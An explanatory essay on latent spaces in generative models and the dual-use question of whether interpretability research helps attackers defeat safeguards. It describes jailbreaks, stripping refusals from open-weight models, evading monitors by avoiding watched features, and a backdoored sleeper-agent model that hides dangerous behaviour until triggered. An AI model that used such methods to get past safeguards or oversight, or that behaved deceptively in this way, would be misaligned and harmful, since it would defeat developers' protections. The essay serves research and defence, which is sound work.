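# Interpretable latent spaces and adversarial prompts: the dual-use question for generative models

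## Latent spaces, prompts and safeguards in generative models

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images or other content in response to an instruction, usually a written prompt. To get from the prompt to the output, the model computes long lists of numbers (vectors), and researchers increasingly find patterns in these vectors that people can match to concepts such as "cat" or "airplane". Understanding these patterns may help a malicious user to write prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or to find out what the model contains. It may also help developers to build better safeguards. The dual-use question is how much it helps each group.

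The space of these internal vectors is usually called latent space. "Latent" means hidden, and a user normally sees only the prompt and the output. Researchers use the term for several different things, which are easiest to tell apart by following a prompt through a model.

### From a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise little by little until a picture remains. Earlier diffusion models did this directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that producing 50,000 images this way took about five days on one high-end graphics processor, and proposed running the process on a compressed version of the image instead. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair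 of networks in which an encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the image latent, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values, shrinks to a latent of 16,384 numbers.

*BoxDiff* (2023), a paper on controlling where objects appear in a picture, describes the steps in a single run. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts them into a set of vectors, the prompt embedding. The program fills a starting latent with random noise. Another network, the denoiser, uses the prompt embedding to estimate the noise in the latent. The program subtracts some of that estimated noise and runs the denoiser again on the cleaner latent, typically for dozens of rounds. The decoder then converts the final latent into pixels in one pass.

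The denoiser acquires this ability in training. Developers add a known amount of noise to the latents of captioned images and adjust the network until its estimates come close to the truth. In symbols, they minimise the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise they added, ε̂ is the network's estimate, zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, and c is the prompt embedding.

The prompt embedding enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each layer scores the similarity between every position in the grid and every vector in the embedding, and each position takes in more information from the vectors that score highly. A patch that is turning into fur can draw heavily on the vector for "cat". Many safeguards for image generators work by editing these layers.

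Some newer generators are built differently. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers models that denoise pixels directly, without a compressed image latent, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is part of a general-purpose chat model. Much of the experimental work on interpretability and safeguards still uses versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

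### From a prompt to the next word

A language model that continues the text "The capital of France is" involves no noise to remove. It splits the prompt into tokens, assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of a standard layer as a sum:

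hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ + MLPₗ

Here hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l. The attention component moves information between tokens, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "capital" and "France". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Since every layer adds to a running total, researchers can split the total into the contributions of individual components. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token with a high score, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

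An activation is the vector that a model computes at one internal layer for a given input. Image generators have activations in both the text encoder and the denoiser.

### Three places with one name

"Latent space" can therefore refer to the image latent (the starting noise or the half-finished grid at a later step), to the prompt embedding, or to the activations inside a network. The term usually means the activations in papers on language models, but may mean any of the three in papers on image generators. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer et al., 2026) presents a software toolkit for reading or altering vectors separately in the text encoder, the denoiser, the latents and the decoder. Researchers can also choose which denoising step to work on, so an image generator has many more points of intervention than a language model. At these sites researchers look for directions along which one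 property of the output changes, train small classifiers (probes) to detect a property, or train sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation using a few active features.

An ordinary user sets none of the three directly. On a hosted service, the user types text, which the text encoder turns into the prompt embedding. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]*, a developer page for a hosted image model, lists few settings besides the prompt: the number of denoising steps, how strongly the prompt guides the picture, and an option to expand the prompt. Someone who runs a downloaded model has more freedom. The sample code for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* feeds a ready-made prompt embedding into the generator and fixes the random seed, the number from which the program derives the starting noise.

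People can have innocent reasons to give a model inputs other than text. With a personalisation tool, someone can turn a few photographs of their cat into a new embedding and use it like a word in later prompts. Photo editors can run the denoising process backwards to recover a starting latent from an existing picture. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests safeguards separately against text prompts, learned embeddings and recovered latents. A filter that reads only words can't examine a learned embedding, because the embedding doesn't correspond to any word in the dictionary.

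### What an adversarial prompt has to get past

An adversarial prompt is an input written or optimised to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. For chatbots, the common term is "jailbreak". Some adversarial prompts are readable sentences that disguise a request, while others come from an automated search and look like gibberish.

In language models, the main obstacle is refusal, the trained behaviour of declining a request. Developers build it into the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model processes an input. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards and train it to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by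 more than 100 experts, describes this as a game of cat and mouse, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. One initiative gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Filters outside the model can check the prompt or its embedding before generation starts, and the finished text or image afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a service that uses several such layers. A language model compares each request with OpenAI's policies, and a separate monitoring model inspects all text and images entering the generator, then the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture being shown. For sexual content,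 the filters blocked 89.1% of the prompts and only 10.4% led to a safe picture, so most of the protection in that category came from the layers around the generator. Because the test used a fixed set of prompts, it shows little about how the system would perform against a person who adapts after each failed attempt.

Concept erasure, a safeguard specific to image generators, changes a model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an artistic style, a person's likeness, a class of objects or a type of unsafe content. The direct approach is to retrain the model on a cleaned set of images, but Weng and colleagues point out that this is costly and often lowers image quality, so developers usually modify a finished model. According to *OPSD-Erase* (2026), most methods train the denoiser further, especially its attention layers, while some calculate new attention weights from a formula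 and one retrains the text encoder. Some methods redirect the concept to a substitute, while others only push the image away from the original concept.

*TEA* (2026) also covers methods that leave the weights unchanged and adjust the latents during each run. These methods add computation to every request and work only while the operator keeps them switched on. Erasing a concept through further training changes the weights, so the erasure stays with the model when it is distributed, but the training is expensive and can spoil images unrelated to the concept.

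### Who can read and who can change a model

How an attacker searches for an adversarial prompt depends on what they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. It defines white-box access as including the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data. Many arrangements fall in between. A service may reveal the probabilities behind its outputs, or a developer may let auditors run any analysis on a model without letting them copy it. Permission to read a model is thus separate from permission to change it, although anyone who downloads the weights can do both.

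An attacker with only black-box access to a model can still study a surrogate, a similar model that is open to inspection, and try the findings on the target. Weng and colleagues simulate this by using standard Stable Diffusion as the surrogate for an erased version of the same architecture. Their surrogate is closer to its target than any model an outsider would normally have for attacking a company's private model.

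| Level of access | What a person can read | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs | The prompt, sometimes an uploaded image and a few settings |
| Black-box with a surrogate | Outputs of the target; weights and activations of the surrogate | Anything in the surrogate; only the inputs of the target |
| White-box, without a copy of the model | Weights, activations and gradients of the target | Inputs, plus whatever internal changes the developer permits |
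| Downloadable weights | Everything in the model | Inputs, prompt embedding, starting latent, activations, weights and the surrounding filters |

Companies decide which of these levels the public gets. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that people can reach a closed model only through the developer's interface, and that the developer can see who is using the model, restrict it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and pass on, and nobody can recall it.

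Someone who has a model's weights often does not need an adversarial prompt. Filters are separate programs, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusal takes somewhat more effort to remove because it is in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it, and even fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes does. Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

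Many users can skip even that work, because thousands of open-weight text models that other people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already circulating. The Combating Terrorism Center tested "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models with their refusal behaviour removed, and found almost no guardrails left. Users don't need to disguise a request to a model that no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

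Control over a model's weights helps an attacker less if the model never learned the harmful ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Clever prompts are no more useful against such a model, since it has little harmful ability to elicit. Many people who download a model also lack the skill or motive to alter it, and may find it easier to use a prompt that someone else has worked out.

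Adversarial prompts therefore matter most for closed models, whose users cannot access the weights or read the latent space. These users can benefit from interpretability research only indirectly, mainly through published findings or experiments on a surrogate model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models as surrogates to identify flaws in similar closed models, where flaws are harder to find directly because the provider controls and monitors use.

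## What makes a latent space interpretable

Most findings about latent spaces match a concept to a direction. Researchers expect that moving an activation in that direction will strengthen the concept in the output, and that the activation's position along it measures the concept's strength. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, which covers every concept, but experiments on many models support a weaker version that covers only some. The main tools for reading latent spaces rely on at least the weaker version.

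### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find a latent direction is to collect activations for prompts that contain a concept and for prompts that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

u = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

where h is an activation. Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation consists of just two numbers. Prompts with a boat average (3, 1), and prompts without a boat average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which points along the direction (1, 0). To read a new activation, a researcher measures how far it lies along this direction, which here means taking its first number. The midpoint between the two averages is 2, so anything above 2 counts as a boat. The activation (2.6, 1) has a reading of 2.6. So does (2.6, 4), although the second number, which might track the weather or the style of painting, is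 completely different. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a reading along one direction ignores nearly all of that variation.

A linear probe also reads along one direction, but it learns the direction from labelled examples:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the direction, b is an offset, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for boat prompts and close to 0 for the rest. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the probe gives a probability of 50% at the midpoint and about 65% for both of the activations above. If the boat prompts are also sunnier than the others, the difference in means will reflect sunshine as well as boats. Training can tilt w towards whatever separates the groups best, which may not be the boat.

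Both methods require someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in),  ĥ = W_out z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_out is a direction in latent space, one entry in the SAE's dictionary, and z records how much of each entry goes into the rebuilt activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

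‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which penalizes the SAE for using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. After training, researchers or another AI model name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

The dictionary usually has several times more entries than an activation has dimensions. It is this large because of a second hypothesis, superposition, which holds that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others.

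The pressure to use few features can make an SAE's features misleading. Suppose the second number in the example tracks the sea, and the dictionary has entries for "boat" (1, 0), "sea" (0, 1) and "boat at sea" (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly by using "boat" at 3 and "sea" at 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or "boat at sea" alone at 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the "boat" feature stays at zero on a picture that has a boat in it. This is called absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with "s" that fails to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. They also report that 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may almost never activate, and that retraining the same SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. An SAE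 feature therefore depends partly on the training run, and its failure to activate is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

### Four properties that can come apart

People may call a latent space interpretable because they can decode a concept from the activations, because changing the activations changes the output, because an account covers everything the model does, or because the developers built the model to be readable. A model can have any of these properties without the others.

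A probe can decode a concept that the model never uses. One check is to remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the output changes:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the boat example, this changes (2.6, 4) to (0, 4). If the model still draws boats, it may not have been using that direction, or it may also store the same information elsewhere. The test is therefore more informative when the boats disappear.

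Decoding can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, SAEs and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to predict human emotions. A complicated probe may also compute the property on its own from partial information in the activation. For these reasons, researchers try to use simple probes and compare the results with those from a random network.

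Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model that its developers had trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The experimenters built a difference-in-means direction from a few questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous, none of which contained the trigger. Prompts with the trigger scored higher along this direction than ordinary prompts more than 99% of the time. The direction would be good for detecting triggered prompts in that model, but it doesn't explain how the trigger works.

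Changing an activation and watching the output gives stronger evidence that the model uses a concept, but the effect may not carry over to other prompts. Prakash and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs of prompts, with and without spectacles, to learn an edit to the activations of SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. The edit put spectacles on some characters but not others. It worked for Simba in one part of the denoiser and worked best for Jack Sparrow in another. Even a direction that works reliably may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about a known direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusal.

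Completeness is the hardest property to establish. Researchers have studied small networks trained on group operations, such as combining rotations, in far more detail than any commercial model. Yet three papers have given different explanations of the method these networks learned, each of which fitted the evidence available at the time. The second paper, in 2024, argued that the 2023 explanation was incomplete. The third, in 2025, found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

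Some developers try to make models readable from the start, for example by limiting how many weights or internal units can take part in a computation. Barez and colleagues call this interpretability by design. Most interpretability research instead examines finished models that weren't designed to be readable, though some of them are anyway. People could interpret almost none of the neurons (individual computing units) in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers studied closely. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, describes retraining it with ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The training data and model size stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

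### SCALEX: reading an image generator through its prompts

Much of the work on latent directions in image generators either trains a classifier for each concept or finds directions automatically and leaves people to interpret them. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) avoids both by using prompts as labels. Its purpose is to look for social biases in Stable Diffusion, including ones nobody had thought to test for.

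The denoiser in the versions Zeng and colleagues studied is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the half-finished picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Earlier researchers had found that the activations in its middle layer, which they named H-space, correspond well to meaningful properties of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each of these activations contains 81,920 numbers. The activations change during a run, because early denoising steps settle the broad layout and later ones the fine detail. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a component, already trained by other researchers, that lets the generator jump from noise to a finished picture in one step. They ran the generator on a prompt and kept only the middle-layer activation from the first jump. This produces one vector per prompt in about a second and requires no further training.

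To test for gender bias, they compared three versions of a prompt: a neutral one about a doctor, say, one about a female doctor and one about a male doctor. They calculated

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀)

where h_f, h_m and h₀ are the vectors for the female, male and neutral prompts. The function d is cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. A positive Δ means that the model's default doctor is closer to its male doctor than to its female one.

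They then generated pictures from the neutral prompts and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to count how many appeared to show women. CLIP agreed with human labels on 96% of 1,800 pictures. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for the larger SDXL.

| Profession | Female images, SD 1.5 | Δ, SD 1.5 | Female images, SDXL | Δ, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.33% | −0.0003 | 60.00% | 0.0107 |
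| Scientist | 41.67% | 0.0088 | 33.33% | 0.0172 |
| Chef | 11.67% | 0.0138 | 3.33% | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25.00% | 0.0145 | 10.00% | 0.0398 |
| Farmer | 23.33% | 0.0153 | 10.00% | 0.0472 |
| Doctor | 45.00% | 0.0170 | 23.33% | 0.0371 |
| Police officer | 10.00% | 0.0295 | 6.67% | 0.0616 |
| Engineer | 1.67% | 0.0394 | 6.67% | 0.0428 |
| Construction worker | 1.67% | 0.0428 | 0.00% | 0.0736 |
| Pilot | 1.67% | 0.0470 | 0.00% | 0.0917 |

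In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the default teacher is almost equally close to the male and female versions, and 58.33% of the teachers look female. The default pilot is much closer to the male version, and only 1.67% of the pilots look female. The relationship is loose in the middle of the table, where doctors have a larger Δ than chefs but look female about four times as often. The samples also look small, since all the percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 pictures per profession and probably only one woman among the pilots. At least four of the hundred "neutral" prompts contain "his" or "her", including one of the ten about teachers.

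The readings stayed fairly consistent when Zeng and colleagues reworded the prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, results correlated with the originals at 0.92 when "woman" and "man" replaced "female" and "male", and at 0.72 when the prompts used titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." SDXL was more sensitive to wording, with a correlation of only 0.50 for titles.

Zeng and colleagues also looked for patterns without choosing a concept first. They grouped the captions of 24,700 food pictures by the similarity of their vectors. Soups and sandwiches formed groups, as expected, but so did dishes that had only their square plates in common. Dishes on rectangular plates formed a separate group. In a list of hairstyles, the closest to the vector for a man was a bald head with a beard, and the closest to the vector for a woman was shoulder-length hair with soft curls.

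These results show that associations can be decoded from the middle layer. To test whether the vectors also affect the output, the researchers subtracted the vector for a portrait of a man from the one for a portrait of a woman and added the difference while the model was drawing a king, a farmer and a scientist. All three came out as women. The only evidence for this effect is a few example pictures, with no count of how often the edit fails.

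SCALEX depends on the narrow middle of a U-Net. Many newer image generators use transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers have no such bottleneck, and Zeng and colleagues leave adapting SCALEX to them for future work. The method also converts prompts to vectors but has no step that turns a vector back into a prompt.

### How readable networks are now thought to be

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons. In a language model, a neuron is a single number inside an MLP component. The model multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for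 example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, since a model that represents more concepts than it has neurons would have to use some neurons for several concepts.

Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative values separately, about 90% of cases had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found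 only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how much networks have changed.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons grow new branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the end result might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

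Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Facts usually depend on many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

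In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to make predictions. They had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave the descriptions to another model. From a description alone, the second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This bears directly on the dual-use question, because the model used knowledge of another model's internals to write an input with a chosen internal effect. However, that effect was strong activation of a neuron, and the experiment did not involve getting past a safeguard.

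Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values in the model's "experts", the groups of neurons that it selects for each token, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the LessWrong author inneratom-ai (2026), reports the same kind of test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons by eye, even if every one has a clear label. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

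Other tools are still useful when neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

All of these experiments used models with public weights. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong author testingthewaters notes that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to companies' models with unpublished architectures, but thinks it is reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer.

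### The problem of partial coverage

Barez and colleagues illustrate what they call the partial coverage issue with a hypothetical safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no mechanism for deception. The mechanism may be in the other 70%. They consider this kind of false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research. The percentages are a simplification, since researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they have explained.

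Choosing which features to examine by their labels has the same weakness. In another of their examples, a team checks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature with a harmless description may still contribute to deception, and the team would not have checked it.

An SAE can also reconstruct an activation accurately using a different computation from the model's, in which case its features describe the SAE better than the model. A set of components that is enough to produce a behaviour in tests may miss a backup pathway that takes over on unusual inputs. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined and with which tools, and combine the analysis with ordinary behavioural tests. Others can check a claim such as "We found no deception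 mechanism among the top 10% of components", but that finding does not show that the model has no deception mechanism.

Partial coverage matters most to people who need to show that something is absent, such as a developer certifying that a model is safe. It matters much less to someone who needs only one working direction to detect a concept or push a model towards it. The sleeper-agent detector worked without any explanation of the rest of the model, and an attacker who found one useful weakness would not need that explanation either.

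## The dual-use claim and its four premises

Since an attacker needs only one weakness, a better map of a model might seem bound to help attackers more than defenders. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Interpretable latent geometry shows where a safeguard acts.
2. An attacker can turn that knowledge into an input that they are able to submit.
3. The input works better than anything the attacker could have done without the knowledge.
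4. Defenders who use the same knowledge do not cancel the attacker's gain.

If all four premises hold, interpretability research makes generative models easier to misuse overall. If any fails, the conclusion doesn't follow, though people may still misuse the models in other ways. The premises may hold for an image generator that anyone can download and fail for a chatbot available only through a company's website.

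### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The claim usually takes up a paragraph or two near the end of a longer work. Barez and colleagues treat it more fully than most. They sort the risks of interpretability into four classes and rate "adversarial risk" as current, but expect some other problems, such as tools that fail in deployment, to come later. In one of their examples, attackers "who have model access" learn from a published analysis how a model refuses dangerous requests, then write requests that do not trigger the mechanism. In another, attackers learn which SAE features a monitor watches and avoid activating them. However, in the example beside the "current" rating, attackers use published editing methods to insert false facts into a model, which changes its weights and involves no prompt.

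Barez and colleagues do not think the risk justifies restricting interpretability research. They argue that openness lets outsiders check findings and discover failures, and that a better understanding of complex systems has often improved both attack and defence. They still think researchers should withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, is more tentative. It suggests that someone who knew which internal circuits lead to harmful behaviour could aim a malicious prompt more precisely, but that the same knowledge may enable defences. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, states flatly that attackers who understand how a model makes decisions can find its vulnerabilities more easily. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025)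 lists defence against such attacks as an open research problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the misuse of interpretability as a risk.

Some of the most alarming statements are about people who can edit a model's activations. *GeoLAN* (2026), a paper on making latent directions in language models easier to identify, warns that malicious actors might find a neatly organised latent space easier to manipulate. They would do this through activation steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features in an image generator, likewise describes an attacker who bypasses a filter "without changing the prompt". The paper judges the risk limited, partly because the models studied were already public. Researchers have an interest in concluding that their work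 does more good than harm, so such judgements are weak evidence either way.

### Does the map show the safeguard?

A direction that a probe can detect may have nothing to do with the safeguard. If researchers alter the part they have identified and the safeguard works as before, the first premise is false for that safeguard. It is also false for a filter that checks words before they reach the model, because a map of the model's latent space can't show how that filter works.

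Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, give an example in which the premise looks plausible. They studied how Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, detects security flaws in code. The components they ranked highest responded to signs of safe code, and the model seemed to flag code that lacked those signs. Switching off 20 neurons roughly halved its ability to detect flawed code, which is good evidence that it used them. Al Atiiq and colleagues point out that someone might use this knowledge to disguise flawed code, but they did not test this. They believe the benefits of transparency outweigh the risk.

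An attacker who can only write prompts may need a more detailed map of a model's latent space than one who can edit its activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering as a "coarse behavioral knob" that controls a much richer internal structure. An attacker who edits activations may be able to turn that knob without understanding the structure, but a prompt can't adjust refusal directly.

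### From a latent direction to a written prompt

The second premise does not automatically hold, because latent space is continuous and written language is discrete. A researcher can move an activation by any amount in any direction, but a user can only replace one token with another, and each replacement makes the activation jump.

Let F(s) be the activation a model computes for the prompt s, and let v be the vector that a researcher adds to steer it. Another prompt, s′, reproduces the steered activation only if

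F(s′) = F(s) + v

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Each point in Gemma-2-2b's latent space is an activation made up of 2,304 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would divide the space into 2²³⁰⁴ regions, or about 10⁶⁹³, so 20-token prompts must leave almost all of them empty.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that the equation almost surely has no solution. They treat the squared distance between the two sides as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that an infinite polynomial describes it exactly near any point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it can be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Randomly initialized weights fall outside that set with probability 1, and earlier work indicates that ordinary training doesn't move them into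 it. The result covers difference-in-means directions as well as random ones. Even if someone chooses v so that the two sides match at one token, they will almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem rules out prompts that match the steered activations exactly, but not prompts that come close. It also assumes that models compute with exact numbers, although computers round them. More importantly, an attacker wants a certain behaviour and doesn't care which activation produces it. In their experiments on small language models, Mishra and colleagues found that prompts containing many examples could overcome refusal even as the activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that successfully steering a model is not evidence that its users can achieve the same thing with a prompt. The lack of an exact match also does not show that users are unable to do so.

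Prompts and steering may have similar effects. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that a prompt is a form of steering that shifts the activation at each token by a different amount. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that text could almost perfectly reproduce the effect of a steering direction that makes a model answer in German, but could only partly reproduce the effect of one that suppresses refusal.

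The earlier boat example, in which the first number measured "boat", also shows that steering may reach an activation that no prompt can. Suppose the second number is low when the picture shows real objects and high when it shows written signs. Steering can move an activation from the average without a boat, (1, 1), exactly to the average with one, (3, 1), but perhaps no prompt produces that activation. Suppose the only available prompts produce (1.8, 1) and (3, 6). The first is only 1.2 units from the target, but its "boat" reading is below the midpoint of 2, so the picture has no boat. The second has the desired reading of 3, but it is five units from the target, and the picture shows a sign with the word "BOAT" on it. A program that searched only for the right reading would accept the second prompt. A third prompt at (2.8, 1.2) would probably solve the problem, but knowing the direction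 doesn't guarantee that such a prompt exists.

Something similar happens with real image generators. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from 100 ordinary prompts and tried to recover a prompt from each picture. By searching for text that matched the picture in CLIP's latent space, several programs found prompts that scored well, but captions from an image-captioning model often led to pictures closer to the originals. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reports that longer optimised prompts matched a target picture better in CLIP's latent space without necessarily producing better images.

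A useful vector can also lose its effect when it is converted into the nearest real words. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that near the embedding of any written prompt there are other vectors that make a language model perform an unrelated task. Rounding one of those vectors to the nearest words would produce a prompt with a different purpose.

A prompt that produces the intended feature activation often has the intended meaning too. In early 2024, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar) reported that nobody had successfully optimised text to activate a chosen feature, because text is discrete, and presented a method that could do so with fairly fluent prompts. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a later method. Three raters, one of them an author, judged its prompts for 60 features, and those that activated a feature very strongly nearly always showed a recognisable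 pattern.

A failed search therefore can't prove that no suitable prompt exists. The best practical evidence against the second premise would be a case where editing a direction reliably defeats a safeguard, but skilled people who know the direction repeatedly fail to find a prompt that does the same.

### What the attacker gains, and what defenders take back

A prompt that defeats a safeguard after someone studies the latent space might have been just as easy to find without studying it. The relevant quantity is marginal uplift: what an attacker achieves with a piece of knowledge beyond what they achieve without it. Let S(a, d) be the share of attacks that succeed, where a is 1 if attackers use the interpretability findings and 0 if they don't, and d does the same for defenders. Then

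marginal uplift = S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)

The third premise requires this number to be positive. The fourth requires S(1, 1) to be greater than S(0, 0), so that attackers are still better off after both sides have used the findings. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed when nobody uses the findings, 30% when only attackers do, and 12% when both sides do. The third premise is then true, because the marginal uplift is 10 percentage points, but the fourth is false, because publication has left attackers 8 points worse off.

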